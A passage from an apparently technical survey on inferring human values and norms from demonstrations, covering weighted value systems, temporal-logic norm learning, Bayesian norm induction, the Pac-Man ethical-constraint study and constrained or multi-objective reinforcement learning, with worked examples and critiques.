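The conditions for these tests were nearly ideal. The grades came from the true groundings without error, and the second stage received the exact visit frequencies of the simulated agents' policies rather than a limited number of recorded trips. In Firefighters, moving all the weight from proximity to professionalism raised the average professionalism score over a run only from 4.25 to 4.91. Agents with opposite priorities behaved fairly similarly, so a short record of a real firefighter's decisions might not show which priority that person held. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real sequential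 behaviour.

A method that reproduces the grades accurately also learns any mistakes in them. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe evacuation as less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building, but their grading formula deducts 0.1 from evacuation's professionalism when the firefighter knows the building well. This looks like a mistake, and the network will learn it as part of what professionalism means.

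### Shared meanings and value-driven choices

The method assumes that everyone means roughly the same thing by each value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think this is reasonable in some fields, such as medicine, where people largely agree on what autonomy and beneficence involve. But they point out that fairness can mean either balanced give and take or an equal division of work. They don't expect the assumption to hold in settings such as multicultural societies.

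The method fails when people disagree about what a value means, because it treats the disagreement as a difference in priorities. Suppose a second driver also has weights of 2 and 1 but counts exhaust fumes near people's homes as part of sustainability, which lowers the city centre's score from −2.0 to −3.0. This driver takes the motorway on 77% of trips. If the grounding counts only fuel and the weight on efficiency stays at 2, the method needs a weight of 2.25 on sustainability to explain this. It would report that the second driver cares more than twice as much about sustainability as the first, when they only disagree about what it includes. Learning a separate grounding for each driver would fix the error, but then their weights would no longer be in the same units. The same problem applies to groups in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement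 Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026), which learns one set of weights for each cluster of people.

A further assumption is that people choose mainly by their values and that other considerations only break ties. This assumption fails for the walker with hay fever. If the listed values are efficiency, measured in minutes, and respect for property, measured in entries to the garden, a penalty of 3 for pollen is learned as a weight of 3 on respect for property. This is more misleading than the same error in ordinary IRL, because the output names a moral value that the walker may not hold. Adding health to the list isn't enough to fix the error, because on an ordinary day every walk through the garden counts against both health and respect for property. The two are therefore even harder to separate than fuel and time in Shanghai.

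People may also still be learning how to act on their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies this case, including learners whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy approaches zero over time. It examines which inference methods keep their theoretical guarantees. A driver new to Shanghai who doesn't yet know the fast roads would seem to care little about efficiency. Pooling early trips with later ones would leave some of that error in the estimated weights, even after the driver had learned the fast roads.

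### Trade-offs and absolute duties

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one value makes up for a loss on any other value with a finite weight. The sum is convenient because adding the weighted scores at each step gives a single reward that standard algorithms can handle. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that using a weighted sum limits which priorities the method can represent. They suggest letting the weights depend on stated conditions, so that a driver could favour efficiency in general but sustainability in densely populated areas. A neural network could combine the values in more complex ways, but it would be much harder to read someone's priorities from it.

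It isn't clear that people weigh moral considerations like this. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews with 20 people about which patients should receive a donated kidney. The interviews covered which features of a patient matter and how participants would decide between two patients. The paper stresses that the right type of model, such as a linear model or a decision tree, is not obvious, and that choosing one that doesn't match how people decide can make an AI system less accurate and less trusted.

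A linear model can give badly wrong weights for someone who looks for compromises. Suppose three routes have efficiency and sustainability scores of (−1, −5), (−5, −1) and (−3.5, −3.5). A person who judges each route by its worse score takes the third. No positive weights can make that route the best, because one of the other two always has a higher weighted total. If the person takes it every time, the non-negative weights that fit best under the maximum entropy model are zero for both values. These weights would imply that someone who is careful not to neglect either value is indifferent to both.

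Absolute duties are another case that a weighted sum can't express. If the duty not to trespass comes before everything else, a policy with fewer expected trespasses is better than one with more, however much longer it takes. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single reward based on the current state and action can rank policies this way, except in degenerate cases. They show that such a reward can express a rule for combining several objectives only if a weighted sum of those objectives can too, and a strict order of priority is not a weighted sum.

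For example, suppose each trespass counts as much as 1,000 minutes. One policy takes the pavement but goes through the garden once in 10,000 trips, and another always takes the long way round. The first policy has an expected total of about −3.1 and the second has −4, so the weighted sum ranks the first policy higher, although the strict duty ranks it lower. With a larger weight, the two rankings still disagree if the probability of trespass is small enough.

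This objection is sound, but it matters less in a familiar setting. Skalse and Abate also note that for any deterministic policy, there is a reward that makes it optimal. On an ordinary day, any weight above 1 on trespassing makes the pavement the walker's best route, though any finite penalty may fail when the temptation is greater. They want the whole ranking to be right because, in complex environments, algorithms often can't find the best policy and have to choose among imperfect ones.

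People who believe in duties may not want a strict order of priority either. It would make the walker take the long way round to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of stumbling into the garden, and few people think a duty not to trespass demands this. A limit on violations, with the other values traded off freely within it, seems closer to what they want. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can't express this in general, but the methods that infer a limit on expected cost already have this form. A designer could therefore use constraints for duties and weights for everything else.

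Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' model doesn't represent duties separately from values. It doesn't represent norms explicitly, only their effects, such as the chance that someone will detect and punish a violation. In the model, a person who follows a rule when nobody is watching must therefore be acting on one of the listed values, because the model can't represent the act as forbidden by the rule.

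## Learning norms as explicit rules

Some norms depend on history, such as returning what you borrowed, waiting your turn, and entering the garden only after an invitation. Suppose the walker borrows a neighbour's umbrella and leaves it on a train. If the state records only where people are and what they are carrying, the walker is then in the same state as someone who is in the same place and carrying the same things but never borrowed an umbrella. A reward on states and actions has to treat them alike, although only the walker owes the neighbour an umbrella. An algorithm can learn norms that depend on history if it searches for rules in a language that refers to time.

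### Writing norms in temporal logic

The usual language for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL). It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "in the garden", and joins them with "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if–then" (→). Four operators add time: $\mathsf{X}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true at the next step, $\mathsf{F}\varphi$ that it is true now or at some later step, $\mathsf{G}\varphi$ that it is true now and at every later step, and $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ that $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true.

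| Norm | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never enter the garden | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg garden$ |
| Stay out of the garden until the owner invites you | $(\neg garden\ \mathsf{U}\ invited) \lor \mathsf{G}\,\neg garden$ |
| Return whatever you borrow | $\mathsf{G}(borrow \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,return)$ |

The invitation norm needs its second half because "until" requires the invitation to arrive eventually. Without that half, someone who is never invited and never enters would violate the norm despite doing nothing wrong.

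To check a formula in an MDP, software translates it into an automaton, a small machine that changes mode as events happen. The umbrella norm needs two modes, "nothing owed" and "something owed". Borrowing switches the machine to "something owed" and returning switches it back. The product MDP runs this machine alongside the original process, so that each state is a pair of an ordinary state $s$ and a mode $q$:

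$$P\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$L(s')$ lists the propositions that are true in $s'$, and $\delta$ gives the machine's next mode. A map with 100 states becomes one with 200, and the two people in the street are now in different states. An ordinary penalty could then express the norm, so the formula's contribution is to specify which part of the past to remember.

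"Eventually" sets no deadline, so no finite record can show that a borrower has broken the umbrella norm. Some methods therefore treat the end of the record as the deadline, and others add a time limit to the rule.

### Finding a rule that explains behaviour

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, score a candidate formula by its violation cost. This is the smallest discounted number of time steps that one would have to delete from a trajectory to make the formula true:

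$$\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau) = \min_{N:\ \tau \setminus N \,\models\, \varphi}\ \sum_{t \in N} \gamma^t$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a walk that is in the garden at steps 1 and 2 has a violation cost of 0.99 + 0.98 = 1.97 under "never enter the garden". Cutting across a corner of the garden thus has a lower violation cost than staying there for longer.

A low cost is not enough, since a formula that is always true costs nothing. The score therefore subtracts the cost of behaving at random, and lower scores are better:

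$$\mathrm{Obj}(\varphi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\tau_i) - m\,\mathrm{Viol}_\varphi(\pi_{rand})$$

A genetic algorithm then creates new formulas by swapping and altering parts of existing ones. It keeps those that no other formula beats on both this score and length.

The formula above scores only outcomes. Kasenberg and Scheutz also tried a version that scores the demonstrator's actions, which is needed for learning ethics from people who try hard but often fail. In their first test domain, SlimChance, an agent's attempts to reach a good state succeed only 1% of the time. The demonstrator always tried, and reached the good state once in three runs of ten steps. In 18 of 20 searches, scoring outcomes led to a formula that is always false. Scoring actions led to the correct rule, "always be in the good state", in all 20.

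In the second domain, CleaningWorld, a vacuum robot followed the rule "keep vacuuming until the room is clean", stopping to recharge when its battery ran low. The search never settled on this rule, but in all 20 runs it found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean", even though the room was still dirty when the demonstrations ended. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that these shorter rules describe the behaviour better because they lead to identical trajectories. The trajectories are identical in this room, but a robot that also had a broom could satisfy "eventually clean" without vacuuming. The action-based search took about nine hours on 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that ordinary IRL could have recovered suitable rewards in both domains, probably faster.

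Random behaviour is also a poor baseline for learning ethical norms. Someone walking to the shop reaches it far more reliably than a random walker, so "eventually reach the shop" scores well as a norm even though it is only the person's goal. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) avoids this by taking the task reward as known. It adapts the game that Kim and colleagues used for ordinary constraints, replacing the search for a cost function with a genetic algorithm that evolves temporal formulas. Across four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, the method had the lowest violation scores of those compared, with rewards close to the demonstrator's. A constraint it learned also transferred to a real robot that had to insert a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact.

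### Weighing norms that conflict

A person usually has several norms and sometimes cannot keep them all. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, two incompatible duties imply that everything is obligatory, so a robot cannot use it to choose between them. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give each norm a weight and let the agent suspend a norm for one step, with a penalty equal to its weight. A suspended norm's automaton stays in its current state. The agent plans in a product MDP containing all the automata, and chooses its actions and suspensions to minimise the expected discounted sum of penalties.

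Their example is a vacuum robot with four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), do not let humans come to harm (40,000) and do not interrupt people who are talking (5). Penalties for violating the norms are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. When the robot meets a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three steps, it waits, because the penalty is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97 for waiting and 200 for vacuuming. In another case, the robot finds broken glass and cannot warn anyone, and a human has a 12.5% chance of walking in at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step carries an expected penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage.

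If the robot can warn the human, who is probably still on the phone, it interrupts and then leaves the glass there for good. The penalty is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96 for the interruption plus 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for never having a clean floor again, a total of 103.96. This choice depends on the discount factor as much as on the weights. With a factor of 0.999, the penalty for the permanent mess would be 1,000, and the robot would do better to damage itself. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. Despite the large weight on human safety, the robot would accept a risk of injury below 0.5% to avoid damage with a penalty of 200.

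Somebody had to choose those weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, infer them from a demonstrator's behaviour when norms conflict. The designer supplies the formulas, and the algorithm looks for non-negative weights, summing to one, that make norm-following behaviour resemble what it observed:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D_{KL}\big(\pi_o(\cdot \mid x_t)\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot \mid x_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \pi_w(a \mid x) \propto e^{-\beta\, w \cdot \mathrm{Viol}(x,a)}$$

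Here $x$ is a state of the product MDP, $\mathrm{Viol}(x,a)$ lists the expected violation cost of each norm after action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how strictly the model avoids violations. The observed policy $\pi_o$ gives equal probability to every action that the demonstrator took at least once in a state. This suits a demonstrator who always acts optimally and is sometimes indifferent between actions. But for the walker who crosses the garden on one trip in ten, it sets the probability of crossing to one half.

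The test was a 3-by-3 grid in which the agent starts in the bottom-left cell, aims to be in the top-left (good) cell, and should avoid the (bad) cell between them. Moves succeed 80% of the time. The demonstrator takes a wider detour when it gives more weight to avoiding the bad cell. The algorithm could also choose two false norms, "stay out of the good cell" and "stay in the bad cell". It was given ten runs of ten steps for each case.

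| Demonstrator's behaviour | True weights (good, bad) | Recovered weights (good, bad) | Weight on false norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the bad cell | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.668, 0.332 | 0 |
| Through the centre | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673 | 0.002 |
| Round the far side | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898 | 0.019 |
| Ignores the good cell | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934 | 0.066 |

In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly, although the weights could be far from the true ones. Any ratio below about 1.82 produces a path straight through the bad cell, so the behaviour can't distinguish a ratio of 1 from one of 0.5. In the last case, the algorithm inferred that the demonstrator objected to the good cell, when they actually valued it but found the risk too great. Kasenberg and Scheutz suspect that their choice of $\beta$ caused this error. It is a serious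 error for ethics because the algorithm mistook something a person had given up for something they condemn.

They also acknowledge that measuring a violation by its duration is probably wrong for real moral norms, since a punch takes less time than blocking someone's driveway but is usually worse. This measure could be changed, but the running time is harder to fix because it grows exponentially with the number of norms. With ten norms, there are 1,024 combinations of kept and suspended norms at every step.

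### Learning a community's norms

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) models a newcomer who assumes that most people follow the same norms while pursuing their own desires, so the newcomer does not work out each person's principles separately.

Their rules have a fixed format. A prohibition names an action and a forbidden result, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple on someone else's land. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate norm $\nu$ and updates it after every action $a$ that it sees:

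$$P_{t+1}(\nu) \propto \pi(a \mid h,s,\nu)\,P_t(\nu), \qquad \pi(a \mid h,s,\nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

$Q^\nu$ is the value of the action, given the history $h$, to someone who wants rewards but also incurs a penalty for violating $\nu$. Actions that violate the norm are less likely if the norm exists, so each observed violation is evidence against the norm, and each tempting violation that someone forgoes is evidence for it.

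Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give every norm a starting probability of 0.05, set the penalty for violating a prohibition to 1, and treat a norm as learned once its probability reaches 0.95. In the example with three routes, the walker would have to avoid the garden on eleven trips for the ban to count as learned, with a probability of 0.955. If the walker crossed the garden on the twelfth trip, the probability would fall only to 0.931. In Scobee and Sastry's method, the same crossing would rule out the ban.

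The experiments use a simulated world where agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat. Apples grow back faster near other apples and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Agents own plots of land, and their appearance marks them as cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians". Three experienced agents follow two prohibitions and three obligations, and a newcomer has to identify these five rules from 68 candidates.

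The newcomer learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn without a model of the environment needed millions. It struggled with the farmers' duty to pay cleaners, which reached an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase their cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer tended to infer that the duty didn't exist.

The newcomer also learned many norms that nobody followed. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. One false norm forbade moving when the river was more than 55% polluted, a level it never reached because agents cleaned it regularly. Other errors came from overlapping rules. The method updates each norm separately, so a rule about 40% pollution gets credit for behaviour that the rule about 30% already explains.

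Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms would persist as newcomers replaced agents one at a time. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left persisted even when each agent lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to a single role, so a newcomer might have only one example to learn from. Agents who were unsure of the norms also reconsidered every ten steps which ones to follow, and often dropped a duty halfway through.

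In the last experiment, three learners started with no norms to copy. Each tried out norms at random in proportion to their probability and watched the others. They converged on shared norms without any punishment, but many of these served no purpose. For example, "If you are facing east, don't move" emerged in about six of the 13 runs.

Language models have more difficulty with this kind of learning. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into a simulated café, shop or similar place with one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm from other agents' behaviour and from a red cross that appears over anyone who breaks it. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, then completed new tasks without a violation 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0% of the time, or 90.7% when it was told the norm, so most of its difficulty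 was in working out the norm. The best human attempt at each norm averaged 88%.

The models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from other agents' compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups, and did not drop this supposed rule even after other agents made 173 moves that broke it without a penalty. A Bayesian learner would have dropped it early on. However, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner started with a list of 68 possible rules that included the correct ones, while the language models had to generate the rules themselves.

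### Rules compared with learned penalties

Being able to read and dispute a rule helps most when the rule is wrong. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) learned rules from records with deliberate errors. The true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four tests, their method instead found that whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied, which is easy to see is backwards. In the fourth, it produced $((\mathsf{F}\,Occ\ \mathsf{U}\,AC) \rightarrow AC) \rightarrow \mathsf{G}\,AC$, which few people could check at a glance. In *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) limit how deeply operators can nest, partly because formulas with more than three levels are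 hard to interpret.

Rules can need less data, since a single rule about gardens covers gardens that nobody in the record has passed, while a penalty on one place applies only there. A penalty on the feature "garden" generalises just as well if someone has included that feature. But much of the saving in data comes from what the designer supplies. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan supply the candidate rules, Cho and colleagues supply the task reward, and both Fahim and colleagues and Roy and colleagues supply examples of bad behaviour as well as good. People can also add a rule directly. In a traffic example from *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026), an expert's rule covers situations that never arise in the records of law-abiding drivers.

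Penalties are clearly easier to search for than formulas. Gradient methods can adjust thousands of penalties at once, but formulas are discrete, and the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Short rules are therefore much easier to find than long ones, whether or not the person's real norm is short.

Some methods for learning rules cope badly with violations, while others allow for them. In Cho and colleagues' search, a single demonstration that breaks a formula reduces that formula's score to zero. Violation costs avoid this by counting how many steps break the rule, and Fahim and colleagues accept a rule that misclassifies up to a set share of the examples. Roy and colleagues allow for exceptions in the rule itself, which can require, for instance, that an agent avoid something with a probability of at least 0.9. Such a rule would suit the walker who crosses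 the garden one time in ten.

Learning weights on explicit rules seems the best option when people can state a short list of norms but rank them differently. Penalties are more practical when nobody can list the candidate norms.

### A group standard without a vote

When a group's members converge on shared norms, they have a common standard without voting or adding up preferences. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's world, the five original norms also made the group better off, because agents collected more apples in total and far fewer fields dried up.

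Nothing in this process favours good norms, however. Agents in these experiments comply because they dislike violating whatever norms they believe in, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that this can stabilise inefficient and even harmful norms. The ban on moving when the river is badly polluted would keep a cleaner from walking to the river just when it most needed cleaning. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan expect better norms from agents who comply more strategically. Supervision may also help, although a supervisor needs a standard other than the learned norms to judge them by. In *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), simulated medical agents under some external regulation came to believe core clinical protocols more strongly than arbitrary norms.

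Learners can also converge with very little evidence, because each assumes that the others already know the norms for certain. When three novices are all experimenting, each treats the others' guesses as knowledge, and all three grow more confident.

The assumption that norms are shared causes a different problem when people disagree. Suppose one person in a town never crosses the garden, while four others have no objection and cross on about two thirds of their trips. With a violation cost of 1, the update would still assign a high probability to a ban that applies to all five, so one strict person can set the standard for the other four. This happens because a cost of 1 only cancels the minute that the shortcut saves. The model therefore predicts that even people who accept the ban will cross on 42% of trips, and crossings are only weak evidence against the ban. With a higher violation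 cost, the inferred standard would allow crossing, despite the strict person's objection. In both cases the result depends on a modelling constant, although the group might prefer to decide by voting.

A norm can also be shared in practice and still be unjust. Several duties in the apple world depend on an agent's appearance, and some NormGym norms reserve doors or seats for agents with a certain shirt colour. A newcomer who learns such a norm learns to segregate agents by appearance. The agents kept from the seats may comply as reliably as everyone else, even if only to avoid the penalty. A learner that watches behaviour would count their compliance as evidence for the norm.

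## Acting on a learned constraint while pursuing a task

A robot that has learned the walker objects to crossing the garden still has to get to the shop. If it has a list of forbidden places, it can delete them from its map and plan a route through the rest. Often, though, it has only a learned reward in which the objection is one of several weights, and it has to combine that reward with the one for its own task.

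### The Pac-Man study

In 2018, Noothigattu and colleagues gave an early demonstration using the video game Pac-Man. The player eats dots in a maze and loses if Pac-Man touches a ghost. Eating either of two capsules makes the ghosts "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and Pac-Man can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers chose "do not eat ghosts" as the ethical constraint, which the agent had to learn from demonstrations alone. The constraint is artificial, but it makes a good test because the game rewards violating it.

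The researchers trained two policies. The first learned to maximise the score by ordinary reinforcement learning and averaged 1675.86 points over 100 games, out of a possible maximum of about 2170. The second was based on demonstrations. The researchers had no human players to record, so they trained a simulated demonstrator on the game's reward plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. They then used IRL to estimate a weight for each of four events from 100 of the demonstrator's games. The policy trained on those weights ate 0.03 ghosts per game and averaged 1268.52 points, compared with a maximum of 1370 for a game in which no ghosts are eaten.

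A contextual bandit then chose between the two policies at every step. This is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options in the light of some information about the situation, and learns from the reward that follows. Here the information was just the distance to the nearest scared ghost, plus a constant. For each policy, the bandit keeps an estimate of how the reward depends on that distance. It draws a prediction at random from the range it still considers plausible, follows the policy with the higher prediction for one step, and updates its estimate with

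$$r_t = \lambda\big(R^C_t + \gamma V^C(s_{t+1})\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(R^R_t + \gamma V^R(s_{t+1})\big)$$

$R^C$ is the reward learned from the demonstrations and $R^R$ is the game's own reward. $V^C$ is the value of the next state if the agent follows the constrained policy from then on, and $V^R$ is the value if it follows the score-maximising policy instead. These values account for the fact that a harmless step can lead to trouble later. The designer sets $\lambda$ between 0, which uses only the game's score, and 1, which uses only the learned reward.

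For each value of $\lambda$, the researchers trained the bandit for 100 games and tested it on another 100. Up to 0.215 the agent ate as many ghosts as it could, and from 0.22 it ate almost none. The change is abrupt because every ghost is worth the same, so nearly all of them stop being worth eating at the same $\lambda$. After rescaling, the learned reward for eating a ghost is about −930, so the combined immediate reward is $200(1-\lambda) - 930\lambda$, which changes sign at $\lambda = 0.18$. The values of later states probably account for the gap between 0.18 and the observed threshold.

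At moderate values of $\lambda$, the bandit followed the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score-maximising policy otherwise. This is sensible, since Pac-Man can't violate the constraint when no ghost is edible. But the bandit's only input was the distance to a scared ghost, so it could hardly have learned a different kind of rule.

### What the constrained policy learned

The learned reward contains more than the ban. The table compares it with the game's reward. The learned weights are rescaled to the same overall size as the game's, as Noothigattu and colleagues did before training.

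| Event | Game's reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | +10 | +2.7 |
| Winning | +500 | +53 |
| Eating a ghost | +200 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 |

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that this blends the game's rewards with moral penalties. No reward in the system represents morality alone, so they see no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behaviour moral or immoral. The objection matters little while the agent only plays this game, where the ghost penalty dominates, but it matters more if someone wants to use the ban elsewhere, because the demonstrator's liking for dots would carry over with it.

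Subtracting the game's reward from the learned one leaves −1,130 for eating a ghost, but also −447 for winning and +275 for losing, so it doesn't isolate the ban. This happens because IRL doesn't determine a unique reward, or even a unique scale for it. The penalty method that Glazier and colleagues published in 2022 avoids the scale mismatch by holding the task reward fixed while fitting the penalty.

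The ban was also unusually easy to find, because "number of ghosts eaten" was one of only four features the designers supplied, and every demonstration came from one artificial player that obeyed the ban. Noothigattu and colleagues expect real demonstrations to come from users with different ideas of acceptable behaviour. They also suggest using demonstrations to learn $\lambda$, which determines how much violations matter. At present the designer sets $\lambda$, and the demonstrations determine only what counts as a violation.

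### Combining at the data, reward or policy stage

The bandit combines ethics and task only after the agent has a finished policy for each. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two earlier points where an agent could combine them, but they did not test either option.

At the data stage, the designer generates demonstrations from the score-maximising policy, mixes them with the ethical ones, and runs IRL on the whole collection. This is risky when the constraint is meant to be a ban. Suppose the designer mixes equal numbers of walks by someone who never enters the garden and by an agent that always takes the fastest route, so that half the walks cross the garden. With the task reward held fixed, the maximum entropy model fits these data with a penalty of 0.69 for entering the garden. The garden route is then worth −2.69 and the pavement −3, so an agent that maximises the learned reward crosses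 the garden on every trip.

At the reward stage, the designer adds the learned reward to the task reward and trains one policy on the sum, so the policy takes both into account from the first step. But the learned reward still acts as a fixed penalty, which a large enough task reward can outweigh.

Noothigattu and colleagues preferred the policy stage because anyone watching can see which policy is in control at each moment. This transparency is limited, since neither policy's moves come with an explanation. However, Glazier and colleagues point out that choosing between two policies doesn't necessarily optimise both objectives jointly. Suppose the garden gate is half a minute from the walker's door, in the opposite direction from the pavement route. A robot that follows the fastest policy up to the gate and only then switches to the constrained one has to turn back, and takes four minutes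 instead of three. The bandit's formula doesn't fully account for this, because $V^R$ and $V^C$ are each calculated as if one policy stays in control permanently.

### Letting the algorithm find the exchange rate

In the Pac-Man study, the designer sets an exchange rate between points and violations and finds out afterwards how many violations it produces. Constrained optimisation reverses this. The designer sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the expected cost $J_c$, and the algorithm looks for the exchange rate, called a Lagrange multiplier and written $\kappa$ here, that keeps the agent within it:

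$$\max_\pi \min_{\kappa \ge 0}\; J(\pi) - \kappa\big(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon\big), \qquad \kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - \epsilon)\big)$$

As in Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, $\kappa$ rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while the cost is under it. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\kappa$ changes.

If at most one trip in ten may cross the garden, the best policy crosses on exactly 10% of trips, because each crossing saves a minute. That saving also makes the garden and the pavement equally good at $\kappa = 1$.

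An agent that always takes the best route crosses on every trip when $\kappa$ is below 1 and never crosses when it is above 1. As $\kappa$ moves up and down around this balance point, the agent can meet the limit on average over training even though its final policy crosses on every trip. The designer therefore has to check the final policy or let the agent mix several policies.

A limit of zero makes the constraint hard, as Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) define the term in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. The multiplier can then only rise, and it stops rising once violations stop. If ice on the pavement always leaves some chance of slipping into the flower bed, no policy meets the limit and the multiplier keeps growing.

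### Orchestration modelled on human deliberation

Glazier and colleagues were more interested in the trade-off a person would make than in the best one. Their 2021 system also has a task policy and a constrained policy, but it combines them using multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people choose. In this model, a person considers one aspect of the options at a time, and a preference builds up as their attention moves between aspects. For example, a walker at the corner thinks about being late, then about the owner's flowers, then about being late again.

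In the system, the options are the available actions and the two aspects are the task and the constraints. The running preferences $u$ change at each moment of deliberation by

$$u_{t+1} = S\,u_t + C\,M\,W_{t+1}$$

$M$ lists each action's probability under each of the two policies. $W$ picks one policy at random, with probabilities $w_n$ for the task and $w_c$ for the constraints. $C$ compares each action with the average of the others, and $S$ carries earlier preferences forward and makes similar actions weaken one another. When deliberation ends, the agent takes the action with the highest preference.

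The deliberation model is useful because people often favour a compromise. Suppose the task policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two gives the middle action exactly 1/3, so it can never be the single most likely choice. The deliberation model can make it the most likely. Glazier and colleagues also prove that the model can reproduce any distribution over actions, but only if it may have as many aspects as there are actions. This flexibility has a drawback, because a model that can fit any behaviour explains little about it. It is not known whether the two-aspect version they used can match every weighted average, though it came close in 100 trials.

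They compared the deliberation model with a weighted average on 100 random grids like those in their 2022 tests, learning the constraints on each grid from 200 demonstrations. Across the range of weights, the deliberating agent took shorter paths, violated fewer constraints and incurred lower penalties. Some of this advantage may not come from deliberation. When all the weight is on one policy, the deliberation model always picks the best action, but the weighted average still sometimes picks poor ones because it chooses actions at random in proportion to their probabilities.

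The demonstrations came from optimal simulated agents, so the experiment doesn't test whether the trade-offs resemble human ones. Experiments with people were left for later. It's also unclear whether an ethical agent should resemble people in this way, since the model is designed to reproduce human departures from rationality. Glazier and colleagues suggest using it to predict people's decisions and alert them to mistakes, which seems better than giving a robot the same weaknesses.

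### Rewards that make ethical behaviour optimal

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) give ethics priority over the task. They represent a moral value as a set of norms and a score for how praiseworthy each action is. The ethical reward is −1 for each norm violation plus the score of any praiseworthy action. An ethical policy never violates a norm and has the highest possible total praise score. The agent should follow the ethical policy that does best at the task.

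To get this from an ordinary learning agent, they train it on $R_0 + w_e(R_N + R_E)$, where $R_0$ is the task reward, $R_N$ the penalties and $R_E$ the praise. To find a large enough ethical weight $w_e$, their algorithm computes every policy that is optimal for some weight, takes the two with the highest total ethical reward, and solves for the weight above which the more ethical one earns more combined reward than the other.

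Their example is a small grid game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit a passer-by, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The first two columns of the table give the expected totals for three policies, and the remaining columns give the combined totals at different ethical weights.

| Policy | Task | Ethical | $w_e = 6$ | $w_e = 7.1$ | $w_e = 20$ |
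|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the passer-by | 4.67 | −0.50 | 1.67 | 1.12 | −5.33 |
| Avoids hitting the passer-by | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 3.83 |
| Always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | 2.03 | 2.29 | 5.39 |

The third policy overtakes the second at a weight of 7. Like the value weights discussed earlier, this number depends on the scale of the rewards. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar's *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a version of the same game with ethical rewards ten times as large, and there a weight of only 0.7 was needed. In both versions, a standard learning algorithm settled on using the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

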